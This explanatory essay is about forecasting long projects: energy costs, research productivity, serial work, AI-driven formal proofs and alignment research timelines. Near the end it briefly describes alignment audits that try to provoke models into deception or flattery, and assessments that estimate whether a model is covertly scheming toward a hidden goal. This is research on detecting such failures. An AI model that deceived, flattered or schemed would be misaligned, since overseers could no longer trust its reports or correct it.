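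A forecaster can use the reference class without settling what caused the earlier delays, as long as the new project resembles the old ones, but someone trying to prevent delays needs to know the cause. The review *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) draws attention to a lack of standardisation, which reformers can change more easily than human optimism.

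### Reactors and solar panels

Nuclear plants became more expensive as countries built more of them. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?*, report that construction costs rose about tenfold in the US between the 1960s and the 2000s, and at least doubled in France. Over the same decades, mass production and steady technical improvement made solar power cheaper.

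A learning curve describes how the cost of a product changes with experience. In its usual form, cost falls by a fixed share λ each time the total number of units ever built doubles:

cost of unit n = cost of the first unit × (1 − λ)^(log₂ n)

The formula shows an advantage of small units. China had 58 working reactors in 2024, just under six doublings from the first. A factory that makes a million solar panels goes through almost 20 doublings. If both products became 10% cheaper with each doubling, the 58th reactor would cost 54% as much as the first reactor, and the millionth panel would cost 12% as much as the first panel.

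Small units also make learning easier. A manufacturer can change a panel, test it and change it again within months. In his book, Flyvbjerg points out that a nuclear builder can't run a plant for a while and then redesign it, and that most plants differ from the last one because designers adapt them to the site and to new technology. He calls the result "negative learning", since builders mainly discover that the job is harder than they thought. A reactor also produces no electricity until it is complete.

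Solar projects are more predictable as well as cheaper. The two are separate, since an expensive project can still finish on budget. Boston University researchers found the same contrast in a different dataset, which covers 662 energy projects in 83 countries (pv magazine, *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers*, 2025).

China and South Korea are exceptions to the rising cost of nuclear power. According to Liu and colleagues, China's construction costs halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly stable since. A Chinese reactor usually takes five or six years to build, roughly half as long as a French or American one. The B1M, a construction news site, puts the cost of new Chinese plants at about $2 a watt, compared with up to $15 in the US, although exchange rates and inflation make this comparison rough.

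Repetition explains only part of China's success. Between 2005 and 2010 the country expanded construction to about 30 reactors of two domestic models, but most of the fall in costs had happened by then. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replacing imports with domestic parts, some of which cost half as much. Cheap state loans and stable regulation also helped. Building the same models repeatedly may have done more to stop costs from rising again.

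The French record fits this reading. Within each series of similar plants, the last one cost about 16% less than the first on average, but costs rose when the country moved to larger and more complex designs. In the US, costs rose especially sharply after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, partly because regulation became stricter. Some of the increase therefore paid for safer plants, so it reflects growth in scope as much as a failure to learn.

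### More researchers for the same progress

Research can also become harder as it advances, even when progress looks steady. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures research productivity as the growth rate of a result divided by the number of researchers working on it. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. To keep up that pace, the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017).

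At that rate, each doubling takes about 15% more research than the last. If the next step takes a years with today's staff and each later step needs a share q more work than the one before, N steps take

T = a × ((1 + q)^N − 1) / q

Suppose chip companies stopped hiring and wanted ten more doublings. The linear estimate is 20 years, but with a = 2 and q = 0.15 the work would take about 41. Twenty doublings would take about 205 years, compared with a linear estimate of 40. The work would eventually finish because its difficulty rises only when the team makes progress, whereas a job whose speed falls by a fixed percentage every year may never finish.

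Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to treating constant exponential growth as the normal case. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add about 32 million times as much density as the first. If that doubling took 18 times as many researchers, each would add nearly 1.8 million times as much density as a researcher did in the 1970s, so productivity by this measure has risen.

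Both calculations describe the same history, and a planner should choose between them according to the goal. Someone who needs another ten doublings should use Bloom and colleagues' measure, because each doubling now takes more research. If the goal is a fixed number of extra transistors on each chip, researchers now deliver them much faster. The number of researchers is a rough measure of effort, because chip companies also employ people to reduce power use and improve reliability. Counting all of them would overstate the work behind each doubling of density.

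Chip density doubled on schedule for four decades, so a planner who looked only at that record would have seen no sign that progress was getting harder. But over the same period the industry was doubling its research staff about every ten years. Drug companies similarly kept approvals steady by spending more each year, which hid the decline in approvals per dollar known as Eroom's law.

Planners can check for rising difficulty by dividing each year's progress by the number of people who produced it. If the staff has doubled while the speed has stayed the same, the linear estimate holds only if funders keep expanding the staff.

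## Serial work and waiting for better tools

A team can sometimes finish a long job sooner by waiting for better tools before starting. For example, someone whose calculation would take ten years on today's computers, and who expects computers to get much faster, has to decide whether to start now or wait.

### When waiting pays

*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) solves this problem for a team that will buy one computer on a fixed budget and keep it until the job ends. The paper is partly a joke, but its mathematics is sound.

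Suppose the job would take L years on today's computer, and the speed that the budget can buy grows at a yearly rate g. If the team waits t years before buying, the job ends after

T = t + L·e^(−gt)

An extra day of waiting delays the start by a day and shortens the calculation by gL·e^(−gt) days. The team should buy when the two are equal, which happens at

t = ln(gL) / g

The new computer then needs 1/g years for the job, however long it would take on today's computer. If today's computer could finish in less than 1/g years, waiting only delays the result.

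Gottbrath and colleagues assumed that speed doubles every 18 months, which makes 1/g about 26 months. A job that would take 10 years at the initial speed finishes soonest if it starts after 3.3 years, and it is then done 5.5 years from now. For a 41-month job, the best plan is to wait a year, which saves only about three months.

The exact starting date matters little. A team that starts the 10-year job at any time between year 2 and year 5 still finishes within six years. Misjudging the growth rate need not matter much either. If speed doubles only every three years, a team that waits 3.3 years finishes after 8.0, which is almost the best possible result. The main risk is that improvement stops. If speed did not improve at all, a team that waited 3.3 years would finish after 13.3. *Simulations* (2012), a paper on the pitfalls of computer modelling, uses the same assumption and warns that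 Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point.

### Upgrading along the way

Waiting helps here only because the team buys its tools once. If it can keep replacing them at no extra cost, the growth formula from the first section applies, and a 10-year job that starts at once takes 3.7 years. The upgrading team has done 78% of the work by the time a team that waits to make its single purchase switches on its computer.

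| Length at today's speed | Best start with one purchase | Finish with one purchase | Finish with constant upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Now | 2.0 years | 1.4 years |
| 5 years | 1.8 years | 4.0 years | 2.6 years |
| 10 years | 3.3 years | 5.5 years | 3.7 years |
| 30 years | 5.7 years | 7.9 years | 5.8 years |
| 100 years | 8.3 years | 10.5 years | 8.3 years |

Most research projects fall between these cases. The genome centres replaced their machines partway through, while the builders of a tokamak have to commit to its magnets years before it runs. A team might also split its budget. If it spends half now and half after four years, then runs both computers together, the 10-year job takes 6.2 years. That is eight months longer than with the best single purchase, but the team gets four years of experience with the problem. If computers stop improving, the team finishes in 12 years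 instead of the 13.3 it would need with the single purchase.

### The wait calculation for starships

A starship is hard to upgrade after launch. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, describes an "incentive trap" in which voyagers who expect a faster ship to overtake them have a reason to stay at home, and so does every later generation.

His example is a trip to Barnard's Star, six light years away, with figures quoted in Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar flight. At 150 kilometres per second the trip takes 12,000 years. If speeds double every century, a crew that waits 690 years can make the trip in 100 and arrive 790 years from now. The formula above gives a slightly better plan: to leave after 638 years, travel for 144 and arrive after 782. Leaving a century earlier than this delays arrival by 44 years, and leaving a century later delays it by 28. So no later ship can overtake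 one that leaves at the best time.

Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes almost the same optimum from Kennedy, a wait of about 635 years and a journey of 145, but for growth of 1.4% a year. A speed that doubles every century grows by only 0.7% a year. The two rates would agree if the 1.4% refers to energy, since speed rises with the square root of energy.

The best launch date depends heavily on how fast speeds are assumed to grow. Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) describes a later analysis by the astrophysicist René Heller, who draws an exponential curve from a steam locomotive moving at 1 metre per second in 1804 to Voyager 1 at 17 kilometres per second in 2015. On that curve speed doubles every 15 years, so once a trip took less than about 22 years, waiting would only delay arrival. But readers of the blog pointed out that Voyager dates from the 1970s, and that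 the speed of spacecraft leaving Earth has hardly increased since the 1960s.

Another reader objected to the wait calculation itself. In 1982 he had run a program for a year on a $100,000 machine, and by the time of the discussion a $400 home computer could have run it in under two hours. Waiting would have worked for him only because other people were building and buying computers. If everyone had waited, there would have been no sales to pay for faster machines. Kennedy replied that the world's growth is resilient and that single inventions rarely change its rate. That may be true of the whole economy, but it doesn't mean that a particular tool will improve while nobody is using it.

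The objection can change the decision even when only part of the improvement depends on the team. Suppose speed doubles every 18 months for a team that works on its own tools, as the genome planners did early on, but only every three years for a team that waits for other people's. The 10-year job then takes 3.7 years if the team starts immediately and constantly upgrades its tools, and about 8 years, including the wait, if it waits for the best time to start.

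### Serial work and Brooks's law

A late start also leaves less time for serial work, which adding workers does not shorten because its steps must happen in order. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), gives the example of a skyscraper, where builders need the structure of one storey before they can start on the next.

Serial work differs from a bottleneck. If ships queue at a port with one fuel pump, the port is a bottleneck, but a second pump would shorten the queue. Serial work, in turn, may not limit anything. Suppose a project has P person-years of work that people can share out freely, a chain of steps that takes S years, and n people for the shared work. If both can proceed together, the project takes

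T = the larger of P/n and S

With P = 200, S = 5 and n = 10, the shared work takes 20 years, so the 5-year chain doesn't delay the project. With 100 people, the shared work takes 2 years, so the chain determines the finish date, and hiring a thousand more people would not make it earlier.

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, wrote in The Mythical Man-Month (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". New programmers need training, which takes up the time of the people who know the system. The team also has to divide the work again and keep more people informed. Five people form 10 pairs who may need to talk to each other, and ten people form 45.

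Suppose five programmers have two months of work left and their manager adds five more. If the newcomers produce nothing for the first two months and take up half the time of the original five, half of the work will remain. All ten can then finish it in two weeks, so the project ends two weeks late. If four months of work had been left, the same hiring would have saved two weeks. Brooks's law is therefore mainly a warning about hiring close to a deadline. Ord notes that examples from the business literature cover a couple of years at most, so they are weak evidence about research that lasts for decades.

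### Soares's toy model

In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, published a toy model of alignment research for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. In the model, whether the research finishes in time depends on serial work.

In the model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into 5-year chunks that people can work on in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares thinks it would more realistically take 1,800 people ten years, with 10% of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years form four chunks of serial work, each of which takes at least 25 years no matter how many people work on it.

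If every researcher works effectively, the model gives these times.

| Researchers | Linear estimate | Shortest possible time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 years | 50 years |
| 40 | 25 years | 25 years |
| 100 | 10 years | 25 years |
| 1,000 | 1 year | 25 years |

With up to 40 researchers, dividing the amount of work by the research speed correctly predicts how long the project will take. Each additional researcher shortens the linear estimate but doesn't make the project finish any sooner.

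Soares used the model to argue against researchers who defend work that advances both alignment and capabilities on the grounds that it helps alignment more. Suppose AGI is 26 years away, and a project completes all 900 person-years of parallel work but brings AGI forward by two years. The serial chunks need 25 years but now have only 24, so alignment fails even though the project did 90% of the work, because parallel progress can't make up for lost serial time.

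His example of parallel work is studying how an AI system behaves, since many people can make observations at once. Developing theories of how minds work seems more serial to him, because researchers need the right concepts before they can take the next step. He compares this work to general relativity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, and thinks some steps may need a new generation of researchers who grew up with the previous generation's half-finished ideas. These examples show that some important research was slow and depended on a few people, but they don't show whether alignment needs research of that kind.

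The 25 years is also an assumption, and the conclusion is sensitive to it. Losing two years out of 26 makes the project fail only if the longest chunk takes between 24 and 26 years. The loss doesn't change the outcome if the chunk takes 10 years, which leaves plenty of time, or 40, which was already too long. For someone who thought every length from 0 to 50 years equally likely, losing two years would lower the chance of success by 4 percentage points. That is a serious loss, but a large gain in parallel work could outweigh it if that work was also at risk of finishing late.

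### Do alignment researchers stack?

In 2023 Soares added that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". If they did, a team four times as large would finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each talented newcomer starts a new line of research instead of speeding up an existing one. Assistants might double a leading researcher's speed, but several attempts to get leading researchers to work in the same direction had failed. He also offered a simple model in which every approach succeeds after 30 years of study, so starting more approaches doesn't bring the first success any sooner.

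Readers replied that approaches differ in length and that nobody knows in advance which is shortest. If each takes 30 years on average but has the same chance of succeeding in any year, ten independent approaches produce a first success after an average of 3 years, which is as good as perfect stacking. But a constant chance of success implies that a researcher could succeed in the first week. If every approach instead needs at least 20 years and then takes another 10 on average, the first success from ten approaches comes after 21 years on average. The reply is therefore right only if some approaches are short. Trying more approaches is also valuable because many of them may never work.

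Other readers blamed the field's culture. Academic researchers usually have to build on earlier work to get published, while alignment researchers often get more credit for inventing their own framework. If that is the cause, better incentives might help researchers combine their efforts. Soares's failed attempts are also limited evidence, since large teams are hard to organise in any field.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives a more direct test. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel on the alignment problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. Two human researchers had spent seven days on four known methods and closed 23% of the gap between the teacher's performance and the best the strong model could reach. The nine AI agents shared results through a forum and closed 97% of the gap in five more days. They did best when each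 started in a different direction. Without assigned directions, they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

Researchers who work in different directions can still speed each other up if they can use one another's results. But Anthropic chose this problem because a computer could score every attempt, which is rare in alignment research. When the company tried one of the best methods on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

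The technical report *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) suggests that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. The nine agents in its experiment worked for 800 hours in total. Divided among 1,000 agents, that would be 48 minutes each, but a single training run could take almost two hours, and the agents would need several runs in sequence to learn from earlier results.

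### Thinking faster

AI could shorten serial work by thinking faster, even where running more copies would not help. The distinction between serial and parallel work was also central to an older debate about economic growth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, argued in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance* (2013) that safe AI needs more serial research than unsafe AI, which developers can assemble from many separate pieces. He therefore thought that slower economic growth would leave more time to make AI safe. *Economic growth and parallelization of work* replies that growth helps serial work most, because it makes each person more productive. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would have done in parallel, each starting from scratch.

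The reply is right about thinking, but a serial chain may also include waiting for experiments. If AI systems think ten times as fast as people, but a quarter of a 25-year chunk is waiting that they can't shorten, the chunk takes them about 8 years instead of 2.5. If the systems appear three years before the deadline, they can complete about 9 of the 25 years' worth of work, so people need to have completed the other 16 already. Soares expects very little time between the arrival of such systems and the deadline, which makes an early start more important.

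Ord gives a reason not to start too early. Distant problems are hard to foresee, so specialised research done now could easily address the wrong risk, or be much easier later with better tools. He thinks it could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same work done later. This problem is worst for serial research, which has to start earliest. In Soares's model, however, the four serial chunks occupy only four people at a time, so funders could afford several early attempts at each, even if most turned out to be useless.

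## Cheap checking and the long proof projects of mathematics

Funding several attempts at a hard problem helps only if someone can tell which of them succeeded. Finding out whether a new drug works takes years of trials, but a computer can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language quickly and almost without error. In 2026, AI systems took days to finish proof projects that people had expected to take years.

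### RSA-129

In August 1977 the columnist Martin Gardner described RSA, a new code that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers into primes. He printed a coded message and the 129-digit number that protected it, now known as RSA-129. Ron Rivest, one of the code's inventors, had estimated that factoring even a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. In April 1994 Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland announced the factors of RSA-129, after eight months of computing.

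Rivest's figure was far too high even for 1977. The inventors' own paper, published in 1978, says that factoring a number n takes roughly

e^√(ln n × ln ln n)

operations. For RSA-129 that is about 6 × 10^17, or 19,000 years at a million operations per second. The 1994 team used the equivalent of about 5,000 years on a computer of roughly that speed, so the formula was right to within a factor of about four. What a planner in 1977 could hardly have foreseen was the number of computers. Some 600 volunteers on the internet lent about 1,600 machines, which were on average about five times as fast as the one in the example.

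The team didn't have to trust these volunteers, because a computer could immediately confirm the small pieces of arithmetic they sent in. The final answer was just as easy to check. The two factors have 64 and 65 digits, so a patient person could multiply them on paper in a day or two.

### What cheap checking allows

Checking is cheap when testing a proposed result costs far less than producing one, and wrong results almost never pass. Suppose each attempt costs a, each check costs c, and a share p of attempts are right. If right results always pass, then

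cost per correct result = (a + c) / p

Suppose an attempt costs $1 and 1 in 100 is correct. If an expert charges $1,000 to check each attempt, a correct result costs $100,100. Making the attempts ten times cheaper saves only $90, as Amdahl's law predicts. If a program checks each attempt for a cent, a correct result costs $101, and making the attempts ten times cheaper lowers that to $11.

The checker's error rate matters at least as much. If a share e of wrong attempts pass, the share of accepted results that are wrong is

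(1 − p)e / (p + (1 − p)e)

| Wrong attempts that pass | Accepted results that are wrong, if 1 attempt in 100 is right | If 1 attempt in 10,000 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% |

If only 1 attempt in 100 is right, an expert who catches 99% of errors will still be wrong about half of the attempts they accept. If the checker misses only one error in a million, a team can make a huge number of poor attempts and still trust the ones that pass.

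For some problems, a program can check any proposed solution without special preparation. Epoch AI, a research institute, collects unsolved problems of this kind. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square table of +1s and −1s with 668 rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Nobody knew of one when Epoch AI chose the problem, but a program only has to compare 222,778 pairs of rows to check a candidate.

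### Formal proof and the Kepler conjecture

Most mathematical arguments are harder to check than a table of numbers. The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal spheres can fill more than about 74% of space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that combined about 300 pages of text with large computer calculations. After several years, the referees said they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all of it.

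Hales then set out to write a formal proof, in which every step follows by a fixed rule from the axioms or from earlier steps. Checking such a proof requires no understanding of the subject, so a program can do it. When he launched the project in 2003, he estimated that it would take about 20 years of work. His team finished in August 2014, after eleven and a half years. That is little more than half his estimate if he meant calendar time, but he may well have been right about the labour. The final paper has 22 authors, who would have contributed 22 person-years if they spent an average of one year each on the project.

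Most of the recent projects use Lean, a programming language that doubles as a proof checker. A mathematician can write "if x is less than 2, then x + 3 is less than 5" without explaining why. In Lean, the proof has to name the rule that adding the same number to both sides preserves an inequality. It also has to build on theorems that someone has already formalized, and most of mathematics had not been formalized when these projects began. Mathlib, the main library of such theorems, has about 2.1 million lines of code and took volunteers years to write. Checking is quick. One tool in the *LeanFlow Poster* takes 0.03 to 0.05 seconds per check.

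### Fermat's Last Theorem

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Two months later, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles took a year to repair it and published the corrected proof in 1995.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in 2024, with £1 million in funding for five years. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, he explains that he had promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. In August 2026, dozens of copies of Anthropic's model Claude proved the whole theorem from the axioms in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, and the final proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the only Lean code people wrote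 was the one-line statement of the goal. Buzzard compiled the code himself and confirmed that it checks out.

The two projects differ in more than speed. Buzzard is formalizing a modern proof and adding its basic concepts to Mathlib, whereas Claude followed a 1995 account of Wiles's argument. Claude's proof covers only prime exponents from 17 upward, but earlier researchers had already formalized the smaller cases. The 11 days don't include the years of work that went into Mathlib.

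Buzzard wonders whether Anthropic spent more than his £1 million. Anthropic reports that the agents produced about six billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write in. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, that output would cost about $150,000, and the text the agents had to read would add to the cost. In a smaller experiment, agents using three personal subscriptions formalized Vinogradov's theorem, a well-known result about sums of three primes, in three days.

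The agents failed in their first attempts because they lost track of the project and stopped working together well. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform built by researchers at Columbia University and their collaborators. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory involved, describes the platform's main idea as a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. Prove2Me keeps each statement separate from its proof, so one agent can use a theorem while another is still trying to prove it. Agents can therefore work on steps that depend on each other at the same time, which truly serial work would not allow.

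This works only if people or agents can write down the intermediate statements in advance. They could do so for Fermat's Last Theorem because the proof had been in print for three decades.

Agents can also build on each other's work without inheriting each other's mistakes. If each of the 29,500 theorems had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that all were right would be about 5%. A human team with that error rate would almost certainly have made a mistake somewhere without knowing where.

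Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that by November Anthropic could do the job in 30 hours, a result the company announced in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. That is nearly nine times as fast as in August, although a job is easier to organise the second time.

### The finite simple groups

A larger project followed within weeks. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the basic pieces from which all finite groups are built, and the classification theorem lists every finite simple group. Scientific American puts the theorem's proof at about 15,000 pages, spread across hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. Other counts are closer to 10,000 pages.

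Formalizing the Feit–Thompson theorem, just one part of the classification of finite simple groups, had taken 15 people six years. In November 2024, a user quoted in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024) thought it would be "hopeless" to ask people to formalize the rest because the proof was so long. The same user suggested it as a challenge for AI, since its arguments need much less advanced machinery than the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. This turned out to be a good forecast, and it was based on the kind of work that remained rather than the amount.

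The Chinese newspaper report *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes a team at Tsinghua University in Beijing that began using AI agents on the problem in January 2026. By 2 August the agents had worked through 1,037 pages of the literature and proved four major theorems, including Feit–Thompson. The full proof is nearly 20,000 pages long, according to the report, and one of the researchers said a complete formalization was still a very long way off.

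At about 5.4 pages a day, a linear estimate gave 4.5 to 10 years for the rest, depending on which page count is right. The newspaper printed its report on 3 September, and the company Axiom Math released a complete formalization on 26 October. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) says the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean.

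People contributed more to formalizing the classification of finite simple groups than to Anthropic's Fermat proof. Axiom's *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 contributors and shows the blueprint that Axiom's agents started from. But even if all 31 had worked every day of the 24-day project, their work would have totaled only about two person-years, compared with up to 90 for the Feit–Thompson theorem alone.

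The Tsinghua team's estimate would have failed partly because another team had more powerful methods and perhaps a larger computing budget. A planner who measures only the current team's speed can't see either. Running independent tasks in parallel made the Tsinghua project's work 4.2 times as fast. Its longest chain of theorems, each depending on the one before, had 458 links.

The project also exposed mistakes in the published literature. Axiom reports 34 noteworthy departures from that literature, the largest of which concerns the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The team found a way around that problem. According to Quanta Magazine, independent experts are satisfied with Axiom's work.

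### From one kernel to 123 libraries

Proof checkers also work on software. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system core with about 10,000 lines of code. Its developers spent roughly 20 person-years proving that the code does everything its specification says.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem published security proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) says that such work had taken experts years, which made it impractical for most software. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, says the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs programs on large numbers of unusual inputs to find bugs.

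These proofs cover many more programs than seL4's did, but they show much less about each one. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), 239 test programs built from the libraries will finish without crashing or corrupting memory, for inputs under 64 megabytes in a modelled computing environment. The proofs don't show that the output is correct, so a program that ignores its input and always prints 7 would also pass. The work still has practical value. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed. Claude also proved that part of the Linux kernel follows the published standard for a compression format, which is closer to what the seL4 team did.

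Lines of proof are a poor measure of work done, and counting them makes the gain look absurdly large. The seL4 proof has about 100,000 lines, or 5,000 per person-year. At that rate, 180 million lines would take 36,000 person-years. But AI-written proofs can be very wordy. Anthropic first released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with 17.4 million lines of Lean. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Claude then cut it to 76,000.

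### Open problems

Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification already had proofs, so the agents mostly had to translate them. AI has also sped up the search for new results. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That was more than the total for 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

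Before this wave, the average had been less than one solution a year, so a linear forecast would have put the next 32 more than 34 years away. Extrapolating the new rate would be just as risky. At 32 every six months, the other 68 problems would be solved in about 13 months, but AI systems have probably already tried and failed to solve many of them. The ranking also measures attention more than difficulty or usefulness, since people write more about old and famous problems.

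djbinder found that counterexamples, which are often easy to check, made up a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. These figures don't support the idea that AI is mostly good at finding counterexamples. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found a similar share, 21%, among 372 results that OpenAI released in October after trying its model on about 4,000 problems.

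Checking has had to keep up with this output. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete Lean proof. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three results and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Mathematicians can sometimes check a new result without a formal proof. Fortune (2026) reports that an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939, on a Sunday in July, and that mathematicians had verified the answer by the next morning. By contrast, Harald Helfgott's proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes, announced in 2013, grew to more than 500 pages and was formally checked only in November 2026.

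### The rest of science

Most scientists can't check their results with a program, so tools that speed up the search for ideas may leave them with more ideas than they can test. Suppose a laboratory comes up with 60 hypotheses a year and has the staff and equipment to test 50, so its backlog grows by 10 a year. If AI doubles the number of hypotheses and the laboratory still tests 50, the backlog grows by 70 a year.

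The laboratory can still benefit if the new ideas are better, or if AI helps it choose which 50 to test. But it can't test every idea and keep the ones that pass, as a team with a proof checker can. If the idea is a method for keeping an AI system honest, even deciding what counts as a successful test is difficult.

Some quick checks also catch only some of the failures. In drug research, a laboratory test can quickly rule out a molecule that doesn't bind to its target, but it lets through many that won't help patients. Faster searching then produces more of these candidates. Scientists could get more from AI by building better tests, though building them may be the slowest part of the work in some fields.

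### What a proof checker can't settle

Lean can check that a proof establishes a statement, but not whether the statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is divisible by 7, because there are no such primes to serve as counterexamples. Any theorem becomes trivial to prove in the same way if it accidentally includes an impossible condition. The *LeanFlow Poster* lists subtler mistakes, such as a weakened conclusion.

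This is a small problem for Fermat's Last Theorem because the statement fits on one line, and Anthropic used a program to confirm that it matched the version already in Mathlib. Nobody had to read the 29,500 intermediate theorems. If an agent had misstated one, the final proof could have failed, but Lean would not have accepted a false version of Fermat's theorem. The classification takes more care because an expert has to read all the definitions its statement relies on, which cover 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional groups.

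Formalizing a textbook is worse in this respect, because every theorem in it is an end product. In May 2026, researchers at Meta said they had formalized 26 mathematics textbooks, but Quanta Magazine reports that the work was full of errors. The work was done before AI systems improved at this task over the summer.

New results raise the same difficulty. According to Leech and colleagues, as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements of OpenAI's results matched the original problems. Sometimes the original problem is unclear. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, had to work out the most sensible version of some of them (Quanta Magazine, 2026). AI reviewers can compare a formal statement with its source, as the *LeanFlow Poster* proposes, but this takes judgment, and they will be wrong more often than Lean.

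A checked proof may also add little to what mathematicians know. Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that Fermat's Last Theorem was true, and he writes that we learn "essentially nothing" mathematically from Anthropic's proof. He is excited about it because the same methods could check newer research, including parts of his own field that he trusts less. He still has to write the guide to the modern proof that he promised his funder, and he doubts Anthropic will write it for him.

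## Measuring progress in alignment research

A planner who forecasts alignment research by dividing the remaining work by the current speed needs a unit that measures both. A team formalizing a proof can count the theorems it still has to prove, and a proof checker confirms each one. Alignment researchers have many scores that rise over time, but they disagree about what would count as finishing. Most of their scores are also proxies, like the triple product in fusion.

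### What would count as finished

Some researchers want a theory that explains why a given way of building AI produces systems that do what people intend. Nate Soares's toy model, with its 25-year chains of serial work, describes such a goal, but it gives no way to tell how many steps researchers have completed.

A company about to release a model has the nearer goal of fixing the failures it finds in tests. Anthropic measures this with automated audits. One AI system puts the new model in a scenario, such as working as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to make it misbehave, and another grades the result. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that these audits are very imperfect but the best alignment metric so far. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports an audit of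 Claude Opus 4.8 that covered ten common failures, including deception and flattery. Anthropic's training had closed 72% of the gap between an early version's score and a perfect one.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, sets a stricter goal. It calls for an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that a new model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). The assessment has to show a low risk and be calibrated, so that about one in a hundred models with an estimated risk of 1% would turn out to be scheming. Each new model needs its own assessment, so a company that releases three models a year but can properly assess only two falls behind by one assessment a year.

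Leike proposes a goal that he considers much easier than aligning a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people. Researchers would only have to build a model that matches them at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves. That model could then solve the rest of the problem. He thinks this goal is within reach, partly because Claude already writes almost all of his colleagues' research code. But a planner who adopts this goal still has to guess how long the model would need for the harder part of the problem.

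The choice of goal matters more here than any error in measuring speed. A planner who relies on audit scores would estimate that alignment research is nearly three-quarters of the way to its goal, while one who relies on Soares's model might think it has hardly begun.

### Two published schedules

The best-known schedule comes from OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023. The company set up a team to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", or by July 2027. The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. According to a footnote, solving the problem includes convincing the machine learning and safety community that it has been solved.

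This schedule depended on OpenAI's promise to give the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the four years. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received anything close to that. One of them said that nobody ever told the team whether the promise meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year. The team ended in May 2024, after ten months.

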